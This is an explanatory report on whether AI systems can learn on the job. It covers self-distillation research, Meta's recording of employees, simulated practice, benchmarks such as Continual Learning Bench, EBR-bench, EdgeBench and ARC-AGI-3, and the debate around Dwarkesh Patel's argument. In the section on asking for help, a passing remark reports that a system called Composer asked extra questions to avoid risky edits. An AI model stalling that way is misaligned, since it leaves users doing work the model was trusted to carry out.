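In Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, the model first answers a question x, producing a series of tokens y. It then receives feedback f, such as an error message. Training reduces this quantity:

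loss = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

Here y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before token t, and π gives the model's probability for each possible next token. The left-hand probabilities come from the model without the feedback, and the right-hand ones from the same model with it. KL measures how far apart the two are:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ p(i) · log( p(i) / q(i) )

The loss is zero when the model without feedback matches the model with feedback. Training holds the model with feedback fixed and moves the model without feedback towards it.

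In one example from Hübotter and colleagues, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model wrote "range(1, n + 1)", which includes n because Python stops just before the second number. The feedback was "Don't include n." After reading it, the model reread its answer and gave a much lower probability to the part that made the range include n, even though it hadn't seen a correct solution.

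Suppose the model originally gave a 90% probability to writing "+ 1" after the n and 10% to closing the bracket. With the feedback, these become 5% and 95%. The KL in the loss is then about 2.4 at that point, using natural logarithms, and zero wherever the feedback makes no difference to the next token. Training therefore concentrates on the mistake, whereas a single score for the whole answer, like Nadia's 3 out of 5, would not show which part was wrong.

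Most people who ask for the numbers from 1 to n probably want n included, but the user in this example did not. If a developer trained the correction into weights that everyone uses, the model would start giving other people the wrong answer, so a note in this user's file would be safer.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used worked examples instead of feedback. They compared self-distillation with ordinary imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce the examples word for word. Hübotter and colleagues compared self-distillation with reinforcement learning from a simple score. The table shows how much the model learned with each method and how much of its older skills it lost.

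| Source and new skill | Training method | New skill, before → after | Older skills, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, chemistry questions | Imitation | 32.1 → 66.2 | 65.5 → 53.4 |
| | Self-distillation | 32.1 → 70.2 | 65.5 → 64.5 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, using software tools | Imitation | 42.9 → 63.2 | 65.5 → 56.0 |
| | Self-distillation | 42.9 → 70.6 | 65.5 → 65.4 |
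| Shenfeld and colleagues, medical questions | Imitation | 30.1 → 35.5 | 65.5 → 60.2 |
| | Self-distillation | 30.1 → 40.2 | 65.5 → 65.4 |
| Hübotter and colleagues, programming | Reinforcement learning | 27.9 → 41.2 | 43.5 → 41.8 |
| | Self-distillation | 27.9 → 48.8 | 43.5 → 42.4 |

Self-distilled models learned more and forgot less in every comparison. A likely reason is that the model learns from answers it wrote itself, so its weights need to change less. But some abilities declined more than the average. After the chemistry training, the self-distilled model's score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8, and in the programming study the score for creative writing fell by about a fifth.

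Losses like these could build up. Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in a row without much damage to the earlier ones, but an employee learns hundreds of small lessons in a year. The two groups share researchers, so their results are not fully independent, and both tested small open models. Self-distillation worked better as models got larger, which is encouraging for the largest ones. *iSDFT* (2026) treats Shenfeld and colleagues' method as the extreme case, in which the model moves as far as possible towards a copy of itself that has more information, and lets developers choose a smaller step.

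For plain facts, looking things up still worked slightly better than self-distillation. Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model about natural disasters that had happened after its training. It got 89% of the questions fully right after self-distillation and 80% after imitating sample answers, but only 9% after training on the articles themselves. A model with the right article in its context window got 91%. The 89% result also required another AI to write questions and answers about each article. A wholesaler that wants Marlow's rule followed would therefore do better to write it down where the model can look it up.

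Self-distillation makes more sense for skills that are hard to write down. Patel suggests that a model could work with someone for a week and, if that person approved of the result, be trained to store what it had learned in its weights. The model would still need to have learned the right things that week. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary user conversations, where nobody has checked the examples, to future research.

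### Recording people at work

Workers also learn by watching experts, and an AI company can record far more expert work than an apprentice could watch. In April 2026, Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* reported that Meta was installing software on its US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional screenshots. Meta wanted to build agents that can do office work on their own. Its models had trouble with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, according to eWeek's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements for AI Training*, and an internal memo told staff they could help "simply by doing their daily work".

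By early June more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the recording, and Meta let staff pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Later that month Meta paused the programme after the collected data became visible across the company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). It was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

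A recording of this kind leaves out most of what Priya's surgeon did for her. It shows that an employee opened and closed a customer's file, but not what the employee was checking. Shenfeld and colleagues found that examples without reasoning can do harm. They took a model that reasons in writing before it answers and trained it to imitate medical answers that came without reasoning. Its responses got shorter and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. When they used self-distillation on the same examples instead, accuracy rose to 43.7%.

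An apprentice also gets help after making a mistake, while a model that only copies experts has few examples of how to recover from one. If a task takes 100 clicks and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish without an error in only about 37% of attempts. In the rest, it reaches a screen that a competent employee seldom opens, so the recordings of experts may contain nothing to copy.

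### Rehearsing in a simulation

A model can practice a job in a simulated version of it. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) says that a supply chain of companies already builds practice environments for tasks such as browsing the web or making financial models in Excel. A thousand copies of a model can try the same task from the same starting point, and training then reinforces whatever worked.

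These exercises mostly build general skills, rather than targeting a weakness that someone has noticed at work. In deliberate practice, a teacher would watch the model at the wholesaler, notice that it handles part-payments badly, and set it 40 problems on them.

Some jobs are also hard to simulate. Cursor's developers find a programmer's computer much easier to simulate than the programmer using it. Patel points out that nobody can rerun a court case or a new business a thousand times to see which decision mattered, and that the result may take years.

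Patel suggests that future models might build their own simulations of what they see at work, practise in them, and update their weights. He calls this dreaming, a name OpenAI and Anthropic also use for features that only rewrite notes. A system called EfficientZero already does something similar in games. Given two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human novice, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every real step. Patel considers the idea much more speculative for ordinary work.

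A simulation can't supply facts that nobody put into it. The model could practise on a simulated Marlow many times without learning the rule about the order number, unless it already had some evidence of it. Rehearsal would help more with skills like negotiating with a late payer, where the model may have most of the facts but needs practice.

### Asking for help, and getting an answer

Some AI systems now ask people for feedback without much prompting. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the result. In Codex, it can do other work while it waits. If nobody replies, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where it can, but holds off on decisions with serious consequences. OpenAI doesn't report how often people answer.

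More questions are not always a good sign, since a system may ask them to avoid risky edits, as Composer did. An AI system is unlikely to be embarrassed as the call-centre agents were, but its users still have to spend time replying, and they have less reason to do so than a colleague would. Correcting Nadia once improved her decisions for months, but if a model loses a correction when the session closes, the user will have to explain it again.

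Companies partly avoid the problem by collecting feedback that nobody has to write. Cursor checks whether an edit stays in the code. Anthropic lets a customer describe good work once, and a separate AI grader then checks each attempt and points out what needs to change. This improved success rates by up to 10 percentage points in Anthropic's tests. But if the customer forgot to mention Marlow's order number, the agent and the grader would both miss it, while a human colleague might have known about it.

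### Human mechanisms and their AI counterparts

Most methods in ordinary use in late 2026 either adapt an AI system to one workplace without changing its weights, or change its weights in the same way for every customer. Human workers, by contrast, adapt to their particular workplace through experience that changes the workers themselves.

| How people learn | AI counterpart | In ordinary use in late 2026? | What is lacking |
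|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Reinforcement learning; pooled updates from users | Yes before release; afterwards in a few products, such as Cursor | Repeating one customer's work doesn't normally change the weights |
| Task results | Error messages in the context window; accepted or rejected suggestions | Yes within a session; pooled training in a few products | Results that arrive after the session are lost unless someone records them |
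| Explained correction | Notes; self-distillation | Notes yes; self-distillation from one customer's corrections is still research | Notes need rereading; training may spread a local preference or erode older skills |
| Designed practice | Training in simulated tasks | Yes, mostly before release | Exercises aimed at a weakness that shows up in a particular workplace |
| Watching an expert | Training on worked examples or recordings of staff | Worked examples yes; Meta suspended its recording programme | The expert's reasons, and help in recovering from mistakes |
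| Inherited procedures | Company documents, shared notes and playbooks | Yes | Knowledge nobody has written down, and someone to keep the rest up to date |

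## Tests of whether AI systems improve with experience

Notes, playbooks and long context windows let an AI system keep a record of its work, but that doesn't guarantee that its later work will be better. In 2026, several groups tested whether AI systems improve with experience. Around the middle of the year, the leading models improved little or not at all. More recent models improve at a long board game almost as much as people do. But even the longest tests cover only a few days of work, and nearly all the feedback in them comes from software.

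### Separating learning from skill

A model that scores well at the end of a test may have been just as good at the start, so the final score alone doesn't show that it learned anything. Most benchmarks can't show whether a model learns during the test because they reset it before every question. Removing the resets would help only if working on one question prepared the model for later ones. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), the Berkeley researcher Parth Asawa points out that solving one problem in a mathematics competition does little to prepare anyone for the next.

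Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore wrote sequences of problems that have something in common for a system to discover. They run each system through a sequence with its earlier experience, and again with a reset before every problem. The gain is the difference between the two average scores:

gain = r_with − r_without

A system that already does well has less room to improve, so they also divide the gain by the room that was left:

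normalised gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

Here r_max is the highest possible score. In one of their tasks, a model answers questions about an unfamiliar database and can make up to 15 queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the share of the 15 queries it used, and a wrong answer scores 0. Suppose one model needs six queries per question when it starts fresh and three with experience. Its score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so its gain is 0.2 and its normalised gain is 0.2 / 0.4, or 50%. A model that needs three queries either way also ends on 0.8, but its gain is zero.

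A normalised gain of 100% is impossible on this task, because the model would have to answer every question without querying the database, including the first, when it has never seen the database. A score of 25% therefore doesn't mean that a system learned a quarter of what a perfect learner would have. A weak system can also show a large gain just because it started badly, so Asawa recommends looking at gain, total score and cost together.

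### Six kinds of work

Continual Learning Bench contains 301 problems in six sequences. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help. The last column of this table describes the system with the highest gain, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window.

| Task | Problems | What experience could teach | Learning by the top system |
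|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a furniture shop's sales | 12 | Growth rates by product and city | Clear by the third problem |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | Clear and steady |
| Answering questions about a database | 40 | Where the data is and how it is coded | Mainly fewer complete failures |
| Fixing bugs in two codebases | 19 | Where the code is and how to test it | Minimal |
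| Playing poker against fixed strategies | 120 | Each opponent's habits | Minimal |
| Estimating survival from medical studies | 20 | Which traits affect survival | Minimal |

The bug-fixing result is surprising because METR's contractors lost more than an hour per issue to unfamiliar code. However, both codebases are public Python libraries, so the model may have known them from its training and had less to learn. The medical task gives no feedback between problems. Experts judged that a system could still learn by comparing the studies, but experienced people often fail to learn in this kind of setting too.

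The database task also tests whether a system can discard outdated information. After question 20, the researchers change the database, for example by adding a column with new prices for electronics while leaving the old column in place. A query that worked on question 10 still runs on question 30, but it returns an old price. The researchers tell the model that the database has changed, and the model gets feedback when its answers are wrong. Even so, models often kept relying on incorrect early conclusions.

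Asawa describes a similar failure in sales forecasting. A model forecast too high and lowered its next forecast. When that was too low, it went back to the first number instead of trying one in between. In the medical task, a model dismissed new data as belonging to a different study, although there was no such study.

### Does a memory system help?

The best normalised gain, 25.4%, came from leaving everything in the context window. Asawa and colleagues conclude that this approach beats systems built to manage memory, but the evidence for that is weaker than it first looks. Snorkel AI, the data company that helped build the benchmark, runs the *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, which had revised figures by late November 2026. The table compares five ways of keeping experience, all with GPT-5.4.

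| How the system keeps experience | Normalised gain in the paper | Normalised gain on the leaderboard | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Mem0, which extracts memories and searches them | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Codex, which uses compaction | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| ACE, a playbook of lessons | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notes that the model rewrites | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

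Mem0 gained at least as much as plain context at the same cost, although plain context had the higher total score. The paper's margins of error are wide, at about 9 points either way for plain context and 6 for Mem0. The playbook, a method from Zhang and colleagues, looks like poor value here, but it had beaten its competitors on other agent tasks. This suggests that a memory system's results depend heavily on the kind of work.

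Asawa guesses that a model becomes confident in its existing notes and then has more trouble revising them. To examine this, the researchers separated the gain on the first problem after a change in conditions from the gain on later problems. Sonnet 4.6 with notes carried over the most from earlier conditions but adapted less well to new ones. GPT-5.4 with plain context carried over almost nothing and improved mainly through repeated exposure to the same conditions.

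Plain context also benefits from the short sequences in these tests, because a model can fit most or all of its history in its context window. A year of office work would not fit. Asawa says it is an open question whether plain context would still work well over hundreds or thousands of problems.

The leaderboard still lists only the original 12 systems. The newest model among them is Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, so the 25.4% is probably out of date as a measure of the best AI systems. None of the 12 changes its weights, and there are no human results to compare them with.

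### A board game with a human comparison

EBR-bench, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, provides the closest comparison with people. It uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have learned it in training. The opening segment has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours to play. A model plays the segment repeatedly and can take notes, and only its final playthroughs count toward its score.

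The first results came from Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), which found no improvement over 30 playthroughs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. All three stayed far below an experienced player who had reached 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

The models did not learn to conserve their cards as well as the expert did. A player's deck is also their health and their remaining time. Threats in the game cause "fatigue", which removes cards, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and got about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds a day. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round.

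The models also experimented very little. Players choose a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. There are 32 broad types of deck, and 80% of the playthroughs were for practice, but each model used one type for at least half of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through playthroughs 21 to 24 to get to the ones that counted.

Poor notes were only part of the problem. The models achieved just 2 to 3.5 more objectives when Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

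#### The human players

For *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI recruited 15 people through its benchmark developers' personal and professional networks and had them play between mid-July and mid-August 2026. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for high scores. They used a text interface and had the same information as the models. Each could play up to ten times, or fewer if they announced in advance when they would stop, and their last two playthroughs counted. Two people dropped out early.

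Epoch AI calculates learning differently for people and models, because it can't erase a person's memory. For a model, it takes the best score from the last two playthroughs in a run of ten and subtracts the best score from a separate run of only two playthroughs, in which the model is told that both count. For a person, it instead subtracts the best score from their own first two playthroughs.

The scores could exaggerate human learning if participants spent the first two playthroughs, which did not count, trying things out. Suppose a player reaches 4 objectives at first and 11 at the end, for a learning score of 7. If she could have reached 6 at first had those playthroughs counted, the fair score would be 5. Epoch AI doubts that this mattered much, because the game is hard for beginners and the records showed people making a real effort from the start. Some participants also already knew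 the game and so had less to learn, which biases the scores in the other direction.

#### From no improvement to nearly human improvement

In July, the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models achieved two to three more.

In the latest results, Benjamin Ou of Epoch AI identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs (*AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*). Opus 5.5's five objectives came from only one version of the test, so they may not count as the first such improvement.

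This overturns the July conclusion. The models must have carried their lessons from one playthrough to the next in notes and compaction summaries, because their weights stayed fixed. In this game, at least, a model can improve with practice at close to a human rate without changing its weights.

#### The card that Epoch AI banned

One jump in scores came from a model discovering how to exploit a single overpowered card. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra had used the card to get a perfect score on more than half its attempts. The card lets a player avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game a test of strategy. Earlier models had used the card without exploiting its full power.

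Epoch AI banned the card in September, though it accepted that using it was legitimate, and the best human participant had used it too. An employee who found a shortcut like this might deserve a promotion, so the ban removes something many people would call learning. But with the card allowed, the benchmark would mostly measure whether a model had found one trick. Several other leading models scored about the same with and without the card.

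Even without the card, leading models now score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best. If anything, this comparison favours the people, because they played before the ban.

#### What the auditors criticised

Epoch AI also paid an outside organisation, Generality Labs, to audit the benchmark in July. The auditors praised the game but thought the set-up held the models back. Models filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction, and giving them many more playthroughs.

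Epoch AI turned down most of these suggestions because it wants to measure how well a model manages its own notes. It tried runs of 18 playthroughs but dropped them because the extra practice made little difference. In its response, Epoch AI concedes that EBR-bench probably doesn't show the most that models can learn.

The timing of compaction alone can change scores substantially. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when compaction happened at 250,000 tokens than when it happened near the limit of its context window, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the same change. These differences equal about 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, as much as most leading models gained from practice in October. If a company gets disappointing results from an AI system over several weeks, the cause may therefore be its software settings rather than the model.

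### Twelve hours on one problem

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, tests whether AI models improve while working on a single long task. It has 134 tasks, including scientific analysis, large programming projects and professional documents, and a model can work on each for at least 12 hours. Human experts would need about 57 hours per task on average. The model can run its own tests at any time and can submit its work to a hidden judge that returns a score or comments.

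The researchers recorded each model's best score so far and averaged it across the tasks. The averages closely followed an S-shaped curve when they plotted time on a logarithmic scale:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time taken to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the middle part is. On a linear time scale, most of the improvement comes early. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the later scores to within one point.

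To explain the shape, the researchers suggest that solving one part of a task helps with related parts. If x is the share of the attainable score that a model has reached, they propose:

dx / d(log t) = β · x · (1 − x)

In this theory, progress is slow at first because few solved parts are available to build on, and slow at the end because few unsolved parts remain. The close fit only weakly supports the theory, because three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for the theory's curve. Averaging also hides long plateaus and sudden jumps on individual tasks, as with the practice curves for groups of people.

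#### Are newer models learning faster?

The researchers also estimate that the best models' learning speed doubles about every three months. They chose 18 tasks on which models released since September 2025 got similar scores on their first attempt, averaging about 7 points, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, improved about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, released seven months earlier. More of the newer models' submissions beat their previous best, though these models didn't always submit more often.

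Matching the first scores was sensible, but it only partly separates learning from skill. When every model starts near the bottom of the scale, a highly skilled one can look the same as a mediocre one. A better programmer will also improve a rough draft faster than a worse one, even if both learn equally well from their mistakes. Because scores can't exceed 100, this measure also can't keep doubling for long on the same tasks.

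#### Learning or just more work

A best-so-far score can rise through luck alone if a model makes enough attempts. To check for this, the researchers ran Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, each totaling 12 hours. One continuous run averaged 43.0 points. Six separate two-hour runs, with everything erased in between, averaged 36.1 when the researchers kept only the best result.

Luck can't explain all of the 6.9-point difference, but some of it may come from something other than learning. The continuous run kept its unfinished work as well as its lessons. If one carpenter spends 12 hours on a table and six others spend two hours each on theirs, the first table will probably be the best, even if that carpenter learned nothing while making it. To separate the effect of learning from the effect of more time on the same work, the researchers could have given a new run the notes from an earlier run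 but not its unfinished work.

Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 did better with a context window of a million tokens than with 200,000, but the larger window's advantage shrank slightly, from 5.8 points after two hours to 4.4 after twelve. If the larger window helped mainly by preserving experience, its advantage should have grown as experience built up.

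However, models do use feedback to decide what to try next. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis of the first detected gravitational wave from the original measurements. It made 224 submissions, and only 27 raised its best score noticeably. The judge scored each part separately, which showed that the model's estimates of how the two colliding objects moved were limiting its overall score. The model concentrated on those estimates, and in about an hour that part's score rose from 64.2 to 89.0. Working repeatedly on one weakness with quick feedback is close to deliberate practice. The model improved its analysis of this particular wave, but the researchers didn't check whether it would have analysed a second one faster.

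### The same model with two kinds of memory

ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience a model needs to work out something new. Its games come without instructions, so the model has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the human baseline comes from tests of about 500 members of the public. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished the level, which makes it a fairly demanding comparison. GPT-6 Astra beat it on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average.

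These results depended on how the software carried information from one move to the next. In the standard set-up, Astra kept only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. OpenAI's own method also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which condenses earlier context. With that method, the best score was 99.9%. The comparison with people used the second set-up.

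The gap was even wider at the "low" reasoning effort setting, where Astra scored 17.5% with notes alone and 98.0% with its reasoning preserved. Its weights were the same each time, so its notes must have left out most of what it had worked out. Yet Astra's notes were unusually good, and it invented a compact shorthand to record objects, rules and plans.

A poor result with notes may therefore be weak evidence of how well the model originally learned. A company that ends a session could also lose much of what the model learned, even if the model wrote careful notes.

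Astra's result shows very fast learning in a narrow setting. ARC Prize points out that the games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The wholesaler's customers, by contrast, change their minds, and keeping them happy is ongoing work.

### Months of work, human teachers and new tasks

None of these tests lasts as long as it takes to learn most jobs. Ten playthroughs of *Earthborne Rangers* would take an experienced player 20 to 40 hours, and a few EdgeBench runs lasted 72 hours. The customer support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study were still improving after several months. A model can do far more work in an hour than a person can, so calendar time alone isn't a fair comparison. But a model that handles thousands of cases also has more chances to write a wrong note, rely on it and build other notes on it.

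*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system must do more than improve its score on one task to show continual learning. It should also retain what it learned after delays and unrelated work, update it when the world changes, and apply it to new situations. Continual Learning Bench partly tests retention in its poker task, where two types of opponent return after the model has played against others, but the top system had learned little about its opponents and so had little to retain.

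The tests include almost no feedback from people. The models learn from scores, error messages and the state of a game. EdgeBench's professional tasks come closest to a workplace, with several rounds of comments that imitate a client's review. But no model had to decide which colleague to ask, interpret a vague complaint, or notice that a manager's correction was wrong. Nadia learned much of her job as a claims handler in these ways. Asawa says such situations are hard to test because researchers would have to simulate the people convincingly.

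Researchers have studied transfer to other tasks the least. A model that improves at *Earthborne Rangers* plays the same opening segment each time, so its improvement doesn't show whether the practice would help with a different board game. Some newer benchmarks test for transfer. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) examines whether agents get better at machine-learning research over a series of projects. It also describes AgentCL, by Shu and colleagues, which uses controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test whether agents can combine what they learned in earlier tasks. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), an agent completes two basic tasks before attempting a harder one that builds on them, and the researchers compare the result with an attempt made without that practice.

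The wholesaler would care about this kind of transfer. A model that has learned to put the order number in the subject line for Marlow has learned one fact, but before sending the first invoice to a new restaurant chain, an experienced clerk might also ask whether the chain has its own rules.

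## Does human learning show what AI systems are missing?

An experienced clerk might ask a new customer about its invoicing rules because an old customer once returned an invoice. Dwarkesh Patel believes that employees are valuable mostly because they improve in this way, and that AI models won't do whole jobs until they can do the same. His critics mostly agree that people learn on the job better than AI models do, but they disagree with him about how much this gap limits the models and how long it will last.

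### Patel's argument

Patel set out the argument in June 2025 in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Patel later defined as AI that could fully automate something like 95% of knowledge-work jobs. The argument has four steps:

1. People are valuable at work mainly because they improve. They build up context, examine their own failures and find small efficiencies.
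2. AI models don't improve in this way, so users are stuck with the abilities a model had at release.
3. Notes passed from one session to the next can't make up for this.
4. AI will therefore take over many tasks but few whole jobs until models can learn at work, and its value will then rise sharply.

Much of Patel's evidence came from his own business. He had probably spent more than 100 hours building AI tools to tidy up transcripts, pick clips for social media and help write essays. He rated the models' work 5 out of 10, even though these are short tasks with text as input and output, which models should be good at. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad and he rewrote them. It made good suggestions once it had his versions to work from, but it lost this grasp of his style when the session ended, and he kept hiring people because they got better over time.

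To explain why notes wouldn't help, Patel compares two ways of learning the saxophone. Normally, a child blows into the instrument, listens and adjusts. In the alternative, the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never played, reads the notes and attempts a Charlie Parker tune. Patel thinks no student would play it well, however good the instructions were.

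In June 2025, Patel expected that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. After that, copies of one model could work throughout the economy and combine what they learned. He thought such a system might soon become superintelligent without further advances in its algorithms.

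### What Patel has changed his mind about

In December 2025, Patel expected AI companies to release an early form of continual learning within a year, but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. He doubted that the first company to make progress would dominate the market, because he expected others to copy it. He also dismissed the idea that automated AI researchers would solve the problem sooner, because he found it very implausible that systems without a child's basic learning abilities would work out how to create those abilities.

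Less than a year later, he accepted a version of that idea. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI has advanced fastest, because a researcher can try an idea and measure whether it made a model better. He also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from its use of AI.

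Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still said that current models are less productive because they lack certain learning abilities. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but Patel says "it can't be my video editor". But he now expects automated research to supply the missing abilities much sooner.

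Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, had made a similar argument in a comment on the original essay. He gave a 50% chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028, because he expected automated coding to speed up the rest of AI research. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he still expects models' need for so much data to "melt away" once AI does the research. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much less convinced that AI research will speed up this way, and his median forecast for full automation is 2040.

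In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) doubts that faster research will remove such limits. He agrees that models will become superhuman at some kinds of engineering, which would make experiments much easier to run. But he doesn't expect this to make the models "dramatically different in nature".

Much depends on whether researchers can measure the kind of learning they want. One measure Patel suggests is how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, and models' results on unfamiliar games improved quickly during 2026. No comparable test exists for how well a model gets to know an employer over six months. Automated researchers might therefore improve how models learn games long before they improve how models learn office work, unless progress on games carries over.

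### Whether learning is the main obstacle

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in another comment on Patel's essay that learning on the job is very useful, but he thought other weaknesses limited AI on most useful tasks. In software engineering, for instance, models at the time couldn't match a person given three hours. That leaves the person little time to learn on the job, so Greenblatt attributed the gap to models getting confused and being poor at working independently.

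Greenblatt and Patel could both be right at different times. Suppose a model gets ten of every 100 invoices wrong at the wholesaler, six because it mishandles part-payments and four because it doesn't know a customer's rules. A perfect memory would still leave six errors. If a newer model makes only one mistake with part-payments, the total falls to five, and four of those come from not knowing a customer's rules. Models have become much better at self-contained work since mid-2025, so Patel's diagnosis may fit them better now than when he wrote it.

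Other weaknesses remain, however. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical problem might stop AI from transforming the world by 2036. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines pointed to models' poor judgement and difficulty checking their own work. Beren Millidge of Zyphra, which develops open models, named both continual learning and models' failure to apply skills beyond the situations covered in training.

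Greenblatt also disputed Patel's claim that reinforcement learning is unlike human learning. Patel had noted that his editors became very good without anyone building a training environment for each part of their work. Greenblatt's best guess is that people mostly learn by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that a model could learn the same way from colleagues' feedback and its own checks. Models need more examples for each lesson than people do, and their checks are easier to fool, but Greenblatt sees these as differences of degree that are already shrinking.

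This seems right about the mechanism, but a large enough difference of degree still matters to an employer. If a clerk needs one returned invoice to learn Marlow's rule and a model needs 1,000, the model will never learn it from Marlow, which doesn't receive that many invoices. Writing the rule in a note avoids the problem, so the argument again depends on what notes can do.

### Better notes and better examples

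Mowshowitz (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks Patel gave up on notes too early. If a model writes well after seeing a few paragraphs in Patel's style, Patel could collect good examples and start every session with them. Patel had also complained that a coding tool undid an optimisation after compaction dropped the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggests putting the reason in a code comment, as human programmers do, so that the tool would find it again.

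He also thinks Patel compares employees with software that has received far less investment. Some workers aren't profitable for years, and American doctors spend four years in medical school and about four more in subsidised residencies. Patel's 100 hours with AI tools is less than three weeks of full-time work. An editor with three weeks' experience might not have satisfied Patel either, although he would reply that the editor, unlike the tools, was improving.

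By September 2026, Patel's team was using an AI agent called Grok Bot roughly as Mowshowitz had suggested. It used a file of Patel's preferences to suggest edits and sent him its best candidates for clips. This description comes from an advertisement on Patel's site, so it is weak evidence of quality. If it is accurate, a file of preferences was good enough for a first selection, but people still made the final choices and edited the video.

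#### Is office work like playing the saxophone?

Playing the saxophone is a motor skill. A student can understand the notes on breath and finger position and still be unable to play, like the cyclist who knows Polanyi's formula but can't ride. A model that writes an invoice has no such gap between understanding an instruction and carrying it out. If it is told to put the order number in the subject line, it can do so the first time.

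The students in Patel's example are also complete beginners, whereas a language model at the wholesaler can already write, calculate and use accounting software. The model is more like an accomplished saxophonist who joins a band for one night. A page of notes on keys, tempos and the order of solos could help that player a lot. But the notes would not help them learn the band's sense of when to hold back, which they might pick up over a season of playing together.

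Office work involves both skills that people can explain and skills that they can't easily put into words. Call-centre agents passed on much of their advantage in conversation, but a video editor's sense of when a conversation has become boring is hard to write down. Even in the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra did much worse with only its own notes than with its earlier reasoning preserved. The saxophone example shows that notes can fail completely for some skills, but it doesn't show that most office skills are like that.

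Patel repeated the example in August 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, where he says the same will be true of many workplace skills. Epoch AI has since found that models using only notes and summaries improve at a board game almost as much as people do. His broader claim that notes can't pass on new skills now looks too strong, though a game that takes a few hours is very different from six months in a job.

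### Reading six months of work

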